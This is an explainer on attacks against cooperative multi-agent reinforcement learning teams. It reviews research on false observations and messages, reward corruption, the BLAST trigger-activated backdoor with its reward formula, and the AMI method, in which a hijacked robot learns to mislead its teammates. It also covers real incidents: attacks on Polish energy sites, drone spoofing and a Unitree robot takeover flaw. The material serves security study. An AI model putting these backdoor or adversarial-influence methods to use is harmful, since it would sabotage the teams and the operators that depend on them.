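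$$P_j = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{jk}}\right|$$

The attacker alters the highest-scoring messages and can use the same scores to decide which agent to deceive and when. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) describes an older alternative, in which the attacker trains a network to produce the false content.

The clearest results come from a simulated road network with four junctions and up to 20 vehicles, each of which can only stop or go. Standen and colleagues compared vehicles that share their full observations with vehicles that learn to send short codes of two numbers, a method called RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning). The table gives the average number of collisions per episode under the most damaging attack at each frequency.

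| Communication | No attack | About 25% of steps | About 50% of steps | About 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full observations | 0.14 | 13.55 | 18.03 | 22.00 |
| Learned codes (RIAL) | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

With full observations, the worst attack caused more than 150 times as many collisions as normal, although it altered messages to only one vehicle at a time. With learned codes, collisions roughly quadrupled but remained below one per episode.

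The codes may be less secure than they look. Standen and colleagues limited each change to a distance of 1, but codes such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are a distance of 2 apart, so the attacker could distort a code but not turn it into a different valid one. The test didn't cover replacing the whole code, which might be possible on a real digital link for an attacker who could alter a message at all.

The timing of an attack mattered as much as the attacker's access. Two of the attacks on the vehicles that shared observations differed only in how they chose the victim and the moment. At the highest attack frequency, one changed the victim's action in every attacked step but caused only 0.17 collisions per episode, while the other changed it in 96% of attacked steps and caused 22. How often an attack changes an agent's action is therefore a poor measure of danger, because making a vehicle go instead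 of stop does no harm on an empty road.

In a simpler navigation game, some attacks raised the team's score from 1.56 to about 2, which was possible only because the team's normal actions weren't the best available. The new selection methods improved the attack in only half of the 30 scenarios, so attackers don't yet have a method that works in every scenario.

Some physical teams share information of the more exposed kind, such as the CoopUQ robots' laser-scanner data and the football-playing robots' positions.

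### Corrupting the training

An attacker who can tamper with training doesn't need access to the team after it is deployed. The simplest method is to corrupt the reward. Guo and colleagues reversed the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each training episode, so that the agents were penalized when they performed best. QMIX and MAPPO teams trained this way won none of their test games on either map.

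The attack turned the largest rewards in SMAC, those for damaging and killing enemies, into penalties, so the agents learned to run away. This attack needs no information about the network, but it is easy to discover because a team that never wins will fail its first test.

A backdoor is harder to find because the policy behaves normally until a trigger event sets off the harmful behaviour. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor in a single agent and used it to make the whole team fail. In the paper, the attacker is either a participant who contributes one agent to a shared team or a contractor whom the owner pays to train the policies. Both can alter the training observations and rewards but not the network's structure.

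The attacker starts from a team that already works, freezes all the other agents and retrains one. In SMAC, the trigger is a short series of movements by an enemy unit at certain distances from the backdoored agent. The series takes four or five steps, so no single observation gives it away. It appeared in only 2% to 5% of the training episodes. For 20 or 40 steps after the trigger, the retrained agent received a different reward:

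$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{fail}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{dev}}$$

- $r_{\text{fail}}$ is higher when the teammates' next observations are closer to those recorded at a moment when the team was doing very badly.
- $r_{\text{dev}}$ counts the teammates whose next action differs from what it would otherwise have been. To find out, the trainer runs the step with the agent's normal action, rewinds the simulator and runs it again with the harmful one.
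- $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two, and was 0.5.

Both parts rewarded the agent for its effect on its teammates. During the rest of training, the agent received the normal team reward, so it also learned to behave well when no trigger appeared.

| Team | Clean version | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3 agents, MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
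| 8 agents, QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8 agents, MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |

These figures are win rates. MAPPO held up somewhat better, as it did against false observations. Once triggered, the backdoored agent left the fight but stayed within its teammates' view and drew some of them into bad positions. The other teammates stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy.

Much of the damage could have come from losing a fighter at the wrong moment rather than from misleading its teammates. On the five-unit map, the triggered backdoor reduced a QMIX team's win rate to 1.9%. Lin and colleagues had reduced it to 3.4% on that map just by making one agent act at random. The comparison is rough because the two teams were trained separately.

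The backdoor slightly lowered the win rate even when the trigger was absent, by about six percentage points with eight MAPPO agents and 3.3 points with eight QMIX agents. To distinguish the backdoored version from the clean one with reasonable confidence, a tester would need to run roughly 120 games with each version for MAPPO and roughly 340 for QMIX. But a customer who bought the policy from a dishonest contractor would have no clean version to compare it with.

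*A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method, which also needed only one backdoored agent. According to *BehaviorGuard* (2026), an attack called One4All poisons a team by altering one agent's observations or rewards during training. One weak point in the training process may therefore be enough to compromise a whole team.

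A backdoor can also spread between agents. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes agents that exchange what they have learned, so harmful behaviour can pass from one agent to another that nobody attacked directly. Fleets with frozen policies avoid this spread after deployment, but if the machines share a network, a backdoor planted in it is in all of them from the start.

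### Are these attackers realistic?

Researchers often criticise each other's assumptions about what an attacker can do. Chen and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to obtain the network's parameters or control an agent's actions. Andam and colleagues add that even records of observations and actions are often unavailable, and that an attacker can't always interfere with training.

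A stronger objection is that an attacker with the access Misalign requires wouldn't need a subtle attack. In a drone swarm, the attacker would have to read the sensor data of at least half the drones, calculate the changes and insert them before each decision. Anyone who could do that could probably also shut the drones down or send them false commands. The small changes would be useful only if the attacker wanted the failure to look like bad luck or bad engineering.

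The limit $\epsilon$ is also a poor description of what a physical attacker can do. In a simulator, the attacker can adjust 96 readings independently. A false satellite signal changes a drone's measured position, perhaps by a great deal, but leaves its camera image and battery reading alone. Win rates from SMAC are therefore weak evidence of its effect. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) designed the battles in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* to test precise control of individual units. Losing one unit can quickly lead to losing the next, which isn't true of a search for a missing person.

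The reply is that an attacker can reach each part of the system by some route:

- **Sensors:** Chen and colleagues suggest that a patch in front of a camera could supply the false input. Andam and colleagues compare their blind attacker to someone who forges satellite or laser-scanner signals without seeing the original measurements.
- **Radio links:** They compare their other attacker to someone who intercepts data on its way between two machines, reads it and passes on an altered version.
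- **Training:** Outsourcing gives a contractor all the access that BLAST requires.
- **Parameters:** Owners sometimes publish what an attacker needs, as the designers of the Interstate 24 system did.

The first two are analogies, and the attack studies don't demonstrate either on a machine. The studies do make each route plausible on its own, but an attacker who can forge a position signal can't necessarily read the other drones' data, and one who has the parameters may be unable to alter an input.

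The most plausible attacks therefore need the fewest kinds of access at once. An attacker who adds errors blindly needs no records and no network, though in StarCraft this often did little more damage than random noise. Altering unprotected messages could do much more if the team depends on them. A backdoor needs access only once, before delivery, and an ordinary movement in front of the right machine can trigger it. Operators who buy their policies have the most reason to worry about backdoors.

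## What can a single compromised team member do?

A compromised agent is a team member under an attacker's control. It can mislead its teammates just by moving, because they observe and respond to it. In the best physical test so far, one hijacked robot in a group of ten drew a second robot away from the rest. In simulated battles, one hijacked unit can make its whole team lose, though much of that damage would also occur if the unit just stopped fighting.

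An attacker who falsifies observations or messages needs access to the data on its way to the victims, but a compromised agent can disrupt its teammates through its own actions. If a hijacked warehouse robot keeps edging into a crossing, the robots coming the other way will brake or turn away. Their sensors work correctly, every message is genuine, and the hijacked robot makes only moves that the fleet's rules allow. The attacker doesn't need the victims' network parameters either, because it can learn by trial and error which movements disrupt them. Behaviour learned this way is called an adversarial policy.

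An attacker can get a compromised agent into a team by hijacking one of its machines or by openly joining with their own, such as a car among automated cars or a solar plant on a shared power line. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) points out that a compromised teammate keeps acting and appears to work. When Zeng and colleagues switched off one of their drones carrying a load on cables, it hung from the load, which any operator would notice. But a hijacked drone that pulled slightly off-centre could be mistaken for one with a badly tuned motor.

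### The blocker that never stood up

The idea comes from two-player games. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used a game in which one simulated humanoid, the runner, tries to reach a finish line and another, the blocker, tries to stop it. The runner had already trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning. The new blocker could observe the runner's actions but had no access to the runner's network.

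The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner moved so badly in response that it usually failed to get past. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested a "masked" runner, whose input always showed the blocker in a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
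| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the blocker from the runner made the runner do worse against an ordinary opponent but protected it almost completely against the attacker. The attacker therefore won through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or exerted no force won less than 1% of games.

The attack worked less well in a sumo game where a player loses by falling over. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, but against two of the three victims it won less often than ordinary opponents did.

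Similarly, the cable-carrying drones coped better with a misbehaving teammate when their policy received no data about the other drones.

### Measuring one agent's influence on many

In a two-player game, the attacker can learn to make its opponent lose. A team is harder to attack because the victims also respond to each other and may compensate if one goes astray. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by giving the attacker extra reward for influencing its teammates. The method, adversarial minority influence (AMI), is named after a finding in social psychology that a minority can sway a majority.

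The attacker trains in a simulator, where it has access to the full state of the environment, its own reward and a record of the victims' actions. It never has access to the victims' network parameters or rewards. Once deployed, it has only the hijacked robot's observations. It can't choose which robot to hijack, so the researchers always gave it the first one.

A natural measure of influence is mutual information, which is how much the attacker's action reduces the uncertainty about a victim's next action. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written $H$. It is 0 bits if the victim's action is certain and 1 bit if two actions are equally likely. For a given state of the environment,

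$$I = \underbrace{H(a_{\text{victim}})}_{\text{minority term}}\ \underbrace{-\,H(a_{\text{victim}} \mid a_{\text{attacker}})}_{\text{majority term}}$$

The minority term is the victim's uncertainty averaged over the attacker's possible actions. The majority term subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the attacker's action is known.

Suppose the attacker has two possible moves. If it blocks the path, the victim always turns left. If it wavers, the victim is equally likely to turn left or right.

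| What the attacker does | Minority term | Majority term | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wavers | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Wavers 40% of the time | 0.72 | −0.40 | 0.32 |

An attacker that keeps the victim constantly wavering confuses it most but scores zero, because the majority term exactly cancels the minority term. An attacker that mostly makes the victim predictable gets the highest possible score, 0.32 bits.

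Only the minority term helps the attacker. The victims' policies are frozen and the attacker's isn't, so the attacker can most easily improve the majority term by adapting to what the victims already do. In experiments by Li, Guo and colleagues, a bonus for full mutual information often made the attack less effective than no bonus, and increasing the bonus weakened the attack further.

### A target for every victim

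Rewarding the minority term alone would push each victim towards acting at random, which is rarely the worst behaviour for a team. A unit that keeps walking away from its group does more harm than one that wanders at random and may drift back.

AMI therefore replaces randomness with a target action for each victim. A second learning program, the "targeted adversarial oracle", picks these targets at every step of training. It receives the state of the whole environment and is trained towards the attacker's goal, so it learns which combination of victims' actions would do the most damage. If the attacker can barely influence a victim, an extreme target is useless, so the oracle learns to aim for a smaller change.

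A third network predicts each victim's next action from the state and everyone's current actions. For tasks with a fixed list of actions, the influence is

$$I_{\text{AMI}} = -\sum_i \sum_a \big|\,p_i(a) - g_i(a)\,\big|$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the predicted probability that victim $i$ takes action $a$, averaged over the attacker's possible moves, and $g_i(a)$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for every other action. The attacker then maximises

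$$r_{\text{AMI}} = r_{\text{attacker}} + \lambda\, I_{\text{AMI}}$$

where $r_{\text{attacker}}$ is its reward for harming the team and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the influence.

For example, the target may be north when the victim has a 70% chance of going east, 20% of going north and 10% of going west. These probabilities differ from the target by 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1, so the influence is −1.6. If the attacker changes its behaviour so that the victim goes north 60% of the time and east 30%, the influence rises to −0.8. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, that adds 0.08 to the attacker's reward.

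If $\lambda$ is 0, AMI reduces to Gleave and colleagues' method. The attack worked best with $\lambda$ at 0.1 in one simulated battle and at 1 in a simulated running task, and higher values weakened it. One likely reason is that the bonus concerns only the victims' next step, so setting $\lambda$ too high leads the attacker to neglect the eventual result.

After training, the attacker no longer needs the oracle or the prediction network. Its own policy is frozen and runs on the hijacked robot.

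### Ten robots in an arena

Li, Guo and colleagues tested AMI on ten e-puck2 robots, a small wheeled model made for teaching and research. The robots started scattered around an indoor arena and had to gather in one place. They had learned to do this in simulation, using MAPPO. One robot instead ran the attacker's policy, which had also been trained in simulation.

The researchers compared AMI with four other attacks, three from two-player games and one adapted from an attack on team observations. They ran each method ten times on physical robots. The attacker's reward increased with the distances between all the robots. AMI's average reward was 5.43 higher than the next-best attack's, and its lead over each of the four was statistically significant (p < 0.05). This difference in reward doesn't translate directly into metres or a number of misled robots.

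Under the other attacks, the hijacked robot drove away and the nine others gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the nine joined the hijacked robot instead. The paper doesn't report how many runs ended this way.

An attacker separates more pairs of robots by leading another robot away than by leaving alone. Ten robots form 45 pairs. If the attacker leaves alone, it separates nine pairs, one with each of the other robots. If one victim follows, both are separated from the remaining eight, which makes 16 pairs.

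| Victims that follow the attacker | Separated pairs, out of 45 | Separated pairs of honest robots, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 21 | 14 |
| 3 | 24 | 18 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 |

If both groups are tightly packed, the total distance is roughly the number of separated pairs multiplied by the distance between the groups. An attacker with one follower therefore scores higher than one that leaves by itself if it gets at least 57% as far away. The attacker gains most from the first robot it misleads, which adds seven separated pairs, while the fourth adds only one.

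The last column is a better measure of the harm. No policy can stop a hijacked robot from driving off, and the attacker is rewarded for that even if the other nine robots do their job perfectly. In the runs shown, AMI separated 8 of the 36 pairs of honest robots, and the other attacks separated none. This is clear evidence that AMI influenced the honest robots, but the damage was limited, since eight of the nine still gathered.

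### Late arrival and scattered fire

AMI also outperformed the rival methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the 12 were SMAC battles. In the other six, each agent controlled some of the joints of one simulated body, and the team had to move it quickly in a given direction.

Li, Guo and colleagues examined one battle in detail, with ten units against eleven, and found that the team failed in two ways:

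- **Late arrival:** Most of the team walked east towards the enemy, but the attacker's movements drew some units north first, so the team arrived in two groups. If nine honest units arrive together, each faces about 1.2 enemies. If only five arrive at first, each faces 2.2. The first group died, and the enemy then turned on the second.
- **Scattered fire:** The honest units shot at different enemies instead of concentrating on one. They might do as much damage in total this way, but an enemy with half its health left still shoots back at full strength.

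The oracle's targets matched this behaviour. Early in the battle, the oracle picked "north" for two units. Later, it gave three units different enemies to shoot at. Its targets were more definite for the two units that the attacker could influence most and more random for the third. Finally, the attacker walked up to the enemy and died, which also counted towards its reward.

### Misled, or just one member short?

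Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that AMI doesn't prove that the attacker's influence causes the defeat, since the team may lose simply because it has one fewer ally. They report that making one agent act at random was enough to severely increase failures.

Other SMAC results support this objection. The team that Lin and colleagues tested lost nearly every game once one of its units acted at random. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) reports that battles became unwinnable once an attacker controlled one unit, so the researchers gave the team extra units to make the test meaningful.

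How much more harm a compromised member does than a missing one depends on the task. In the example of two drones and two sites, a hijacked drone can always fly to the site its partner chooses. This cuts the reward from 2 to 1, which the honest drone would earn alone, so the hijacked drone does no more harm than a missing one. In the voltage example, an inverter that pushes the voltage the wrong way does twice the damage of one that switches off. In the gathering task, the nine honest robots can gather without the tenth, so if they end up separated, the tenth must have caused it.

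The comparison with other attacks partly answers the objection, because every rival attack also deprived the team of a member, so that loss alone can't explain AMI's lead. But AMI may have led partly because it obstructed its teammates more effectively. A better experiment would run the same battle with the unit removed, acting at random, and controlled by the trained attacker. A masked version, in which the teammates can't observe the attacker, would then show how much of the remaining damage comes from misleading them.

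Peng and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing ally by attacking from outside the team. The team keeps all its members, and the attackers are neutral bystanders moving around in the same environment. In one SMAC battle with eight units on each side, the team's win rate fell from 95% to 8%. In a motorway simulation, three hostile cars cut the success rate of three cars driven by learned policies from 100% to 12%. A team can therefore fail badly without losing a member, although hostile cars can also block a lane or cause a crash without misleading those policies. The attack works only where outsiders can enter, such as on a public road, so it would not work in a fenced warehouse.

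### Which member, and which algorithm?

AMI always hijacks the first robot, so it tests an arbitrary compromised robot rather than the most damaging one. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the members whose takeover would hurt a large team most. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five agents out of 100, so the researchers either build up the group step by step or train another agent to choose it.

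Their method also found weak points in teams that follow fixed rules, so this weakness isn't specific to learned policies. The method needs records of how the whole system behaves, which an operator can collect more easily than an attacker, so an operator could use it to decide which machines to protect first.

The choice of algorithm also affects how well a team copes with a compromised member. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power networks. In some of them, a harmful policy partly replaced the actions of a single agent. MAPPO coped better with false observations, but an older method, MADDPG, coped better with altered actions. MAPPO's relatively good results against false sensor data may therefore be a poor guide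 to how it would cope with a compromised team member.

Li, Mao and colleagues also found that a policy that withstands small disturbances to every agent may still fail when an attack concentrates on one. Passing a test with noisy motors on every robot therefore doesn't show that a team can handle one hijacked robot.

### Was it the first attack on a real swarm?

The abstract of the AMI paper claims the first successful attack on real-world robot swarms, as does the journal version, *Attacking cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning by adversarial minority influence* (2025). The main text makes the narrower claim that this was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first real-world evaluation of an adversarial policy. That claim is easier to accept. "Real-world" here means physical robots in an indoor arena, which counts as laboratory hardware on the four-level scale, and the visible result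 was one misled robot.

The attacker also had the advantage of training against the victims' actual policies in a simulator, with access to the state of the whole environment. An outsider would need a running copy of the team, or a good imitation, and a simulator close enough to reality for the attack to transfer. They would also need control of a robot, and Peng and colleagues point out that attackers can't count on this in most cases. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies direct control of a team member as the difference between AMI and attacks that only alter observations.

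No other research group appears to have replicated the experiment. The closest follow-up is the study on mutual information regularization, which has the same lead author. It also used ten e-puck2 robots, but in a 2 m × 2 m arena and with victims trained by MADDPG and several of its variants. A trained attacker again controlled part of the group. Under plain MADDPG, several robots malfunctioned and the group failed to gather, which hadn't happened in simulation. Four methods designed to make teams more robust did much better, but the attacker still misled one or several robots. The result therefore holds for algorithms other than MAPPO, but it has only been shown for small robots gathering in a laboratory.

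There are also physical attacks on other kinds of robot team. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), robots built a shared map, and an attacker replaced one robot's updates with false ones sent under that robot's identity. The finished map showed a blockade that wasn't there, and a real hazard blended into the wall. The map was a neural network, but the robots weren't running a learned team policy, and the attack worked through messages rather than movement.

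Much of the newest work concerns robots controlled by language models. An attacker can persuade these robots with words, which wouldn't work on the e-puck2 robots. In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026), an attacker who controls one robot can use its normal channels to message the others. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists this study and another in which unsafe actions spread from a single compromised robot. Both studies ran in simulation.

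The requirements for an attack like AMI may be easier to meet than they look when all the robots in a fleet share one policy network. Anyone who captures one robot gets a member of the team and, if they can extract its software, a copy of every teammate's policy to practise against. They would still have to build the simulator and return the robot to the fleet before the operator revoked its access.

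## Have machines of these kinds been attacked outside the laboratory?

Yes, attackers have cut wind farms off from their operators and steered drones across national borders, and security researchers have taken full control of commercial robots. As far as the published accounts show, none of these machines ran a cooperative MARL policy, so the incidents are evidence only about the hardware and links that such a policy would depend on.

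### Why a lack of reports proves little

There are very few deployed teams to attack. The clearest case is the speed-limit controllers on Interstate 24, which have probably run for about two and a half years. If a system like that had a 10% chance of being attacked in any given year, it would still have a 77% chance of running that long without an attack. A clean record would therefore be likely even if the risk were fairly high.

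Governments also withhold information. In Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, the head of Ukraine's military AI centre says drone swarms are in testing and "there are a lot of things that we can't say". According to a monitoring group cited in Vakulina's *Lost and spoofed* (2024), authorities in Belarus detained a homeowner the day after his camera filmed a stray Russian drone crashing there.

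The cause of a public failure may not be publicly known. Staff at a Polish heat and power plant first blamed a contractor for what turned out to be a cyberattack. An attack on a team of trained agents could be even harder to recognise, because a deceived agent's log shows a normal decision.

### Thirty wind and solar farms in one day

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also hit a manufacturing company and a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (January 2026) from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers sought only destruction and demanded no ransom.

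At the farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect them to the grid. These sites are unstaffed, so the distribution company, which runs the regional network, monitors and controls them remotely through a device called a remote terminal unit. The attackers disabled these units, and the distribution companies could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity. CyberScoop reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA described the result as a loss of "view and control".

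In two cases, the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. CERT Polska concludes that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

That conclusion covers farms that stop producing, but not what 30 hijacked farms could do to the voltage on their local lines if an attacker made them push it the wrong way. In the earlier voltage example, an inverter that did this caused twice as much damage as one that switched off.

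The attackers could reach so many sites because the sites were similar. Most of the farms used the same make of remote terminal unit. CERT Polska also says that companies in this industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login could have opened several. At least some of the destruction was automated. A fleet whose machines share one policy network has the same kind of common weakness.

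The large heat and power plant fared better. When the attackers tried to wipe its computers, security software stopped the damage partway through on more than 100 machines. Someone had been exploring the plant's network months before the attack, although CERT Polska could not confirm that it was the same intruder throughout.

### From a wind farm to a power plant

The January account left out one victim, a smaller heat and power plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reported that attackers had stopped the plant's steam turbine and process water treatment system the same morning as the other attacks. Staff restarted the plant quickly, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

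Maintenance was being done that day, so the plant's staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they reported the event only for information. CERT Polska already knew about the other attacks and suspected a connection. It then took more than three months to work out what had happened, partly because the attackers had wrecked the device they had used to get in. The staff's repairs shortened the outage but erased the records on the plant's controllers.

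The attackers had reached the plant through one of the wind farms. Both sites had devices on the private mobile network, separate from the public internet, that the distribution company used to communicate with its equipment. Any device on that network could contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used this route, but it found that such networks were commonly set up this way in Poland and believes the same is true in other countries.

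The intruders explored the plant's network for a week before they attacked. On the day of the attack, they were active there from about 5:30 until after 10:00, so the staff began repairs while the intruders were still in the network.

The wind farm and the plant didn't need to exchange data, so an operator can separate them without losing anything. An operator can't completely isolate the members of a learned team that depends on messages, and each link the team needs is also a possible path from a hijacked member to the others.

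A remote terminal unit sends measurements to the operator and passes commands back. An attacker who controls one could in principle falsify the measurements instead of destroying the unit. That would be an observation attack if a learned policy used the measurements as input, and a message attack if other agents received them. At the heat and power plant, the attackers could stop the machinery, which is close to compromising an agent.

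An attacker would need to know more to produce plausible false data than to cause destruction. The attackers collected some of this knowledge by using stolen logins to download files and emails about industrial control systems from their victims' cloud accounts. They were particularly interested in plans to modernise those systems. Such documents could help someone build a simulator in which to practise.

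### Forty-six drones over Hong Kong

In 2018, 100 drones were performing a light show over Victoria Harbour for the Hong Kong Wine and Dine Festival when 46 of them fell. McCarthy, Zheng and Tsang's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming* puts the damage at HK$1 million (US$127,500) or more, at least about US$2,800 per fallen drone, citing a senior tourism official. The official said the drones could normally return to their starting point, but the interference was so strong that many dropped.

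The organisers blamed jamming by outsiders. According to the South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*, an initial police investigation ruled out hacking, so nobody had taken control of the drones. Smith (2018) reports in *Hong Kong Drone Light Show Goes Wrong* that some experts doubted the interference was deliberate. Only some of the drones had lost contact, satellite reception was reportedly weak in parts of the harbour, and thousands of spectators had brought phones. The cause remains uncertain, though the number of drones and the loss are fairly well established.

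If it was an attack, the attacker could block a position reading but not choose a false one, which is cruder than the observation attacks in the research papers. It might still disrupt a learned team, because 46 drones fell out of formation while the other 54 kept flying. In a scripted show, the remaining drones follow their own flight paths, but drones that respond to their neighbours would have had to react to the 46 that fell.

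### Drones steered into other countries

Spoofing gives an attacker more control, and both sides in the war in Ukraine use it. On the night of 1 December 2024, Russia launched 110 attack drones and decoys. Ukraine shot down 52 and listed 50 as "lost", meaning they neither reached a target nor were shot down. On 2 October, it had listed 23 of 105 as lost. Vakulina cites analysts who attribute the increase to Ukrainian electronic warfare. These are Ukraine's own figures, and some of the lost drones could have failed for other reasons.

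Counts from Belarus support the explanation. The monitoring group recorded nine stray drones there in July 2024 and 151 in November. Ukrainians' phones also showed their location as Russia or Belarus, because a false satellite signal affects any receiver that picks it up.

In 2026 the same thing happened to Ukrainian drones on their way to targets near St Petersburg. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists one that hit a chimney at an Estonian power plant in March and another that struck an empty oil tank in Latvia in May. Latvia's defence minister and then its prime minister resigned afterwards. On 19 May a Romanian fighter jet shot down a drone over Estonia. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) notes heavy Russian spoofing and jamming at the time.

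C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Lithuania had counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, and that they reach up to 450 km. Russia denies steering the drones and accuses the Baltic states of helping Ukraine. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic drone incidents and Russian narratives* points out that Ukraine had launched hundreds of long-range drones towards north-western Russia and that relatively few went astray.

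This is a real observation attack, and it requires no access to the drone's software. But it falsifies only the measured position, and the attacker can't access the drone's other sensors. It also isn't evidence about teams of drones. News reports often call large Shahed attacks swarms, but Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) gives this as an example of how people overuse the word.

As in the earlier example of two drones flying in line, a formation would risk collisions mainly if the false signal misled only some of its members. That could happen if some drones are out of range or have receivers that reject the signal. Spoofing can also cause drones to send each other false messages, even if no one tampers with their radio link, because a drone that has accepted a false position will report it to its neighbours.

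### Exploiting a predictable response

The closest wartime parallel to attacks on a learned policy uses jamming, with no false data. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), a Ukrainian officer describes Russian drones that respond to interference by turning back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. His unit switches its jammer on until the drone turns round and off until it comes back, so the drone circles until it runs out of fuel.

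Using the unit requires knowing how the drone responds, but not having access to its program. Similarly, the simulated blocker that never stood up had learned what would confuse the runner. A frozen learned policy could be attacked the same way, though it might be harder to predict than a simple rule.

For a while, the officer's unit also sent false commands that made drones disconnect from their operators and fall. This was a message attack, but it targeted the link between an operator and an aircraft rather than communication between teammates. Such techniques can stop working overnight when Russian engineers change the drones' software or hardware.

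Satellite spoofing may matter less in future for the same reason. One recent Russian drone stays on its route by comparing its view of the ground with stored images, so an attacker would have to deceive its camera to mislead it. A Ukrainian adviser quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* says that autonomous drones still get through the jamming over Kyiv. Li and colleagues' survey of embodied AI lists many studies of attacks that deceive cameras, including physical ones that use altered road signs or beams of light.

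### What do reports of combat swarms establish?

Ukraine has used small groups of partly autonomous drones in combat, but the published accounts don't show that the drones learned to coordinate. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that one Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. The unit usually flew three drones at a time. Other units had flown up to eight, and tests had used up to 25. Outlets disagree about whether this is testing or regular use.

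Accounts also differ on whether people or the drones choose the targets. Swarmer's US chief executive told AFP that people do. OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Driven Drone Swarms in Conflict with Russia* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes swarms that identify and attack targets autonomously. Its summary is AI-generated, so it should carry less weight than the company's own statement.

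In other systems, the coordination is clearly central or scripted. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones whose operator marks an area on a map. The system then calculates collision-free routes for the whole group, and the operator takes over each drone for the last few minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare because they fly without satellite navigation. But it also says they keep their bearings thanks to secure communications, which suggests they depend on a radio link instead.

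Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight. Each has wings of a different colour, which determines its place in a queue of targets. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and cause those behind it to do the same. Suppose the second of five drones loses sight of the first and also attacks its target. If the other three also move up, two drones attack the first target and none attacks the fifth. One missed observation has then changed the targets of four drones, even though no learning is involved.

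Communication can also fail without an attacker. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* notes that early swarm missions overloaded the drones' networks. None of these accounts describes an enemy deliberately setting the members of a swarm against each other. In the Kyiv Independent's article, a Ukrainian intelligence specialist still describes drones that coordinate in the air and choose their own targets as a worrying prospect.

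### Robots that could infect each other

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four robot models from the Chinese company Unitree, the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot. The researchers said that a hijacked robot could then find and take over others nearby without human help. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, so the claim that an attack could spread through a fleet rests on their assessment of the flaw.

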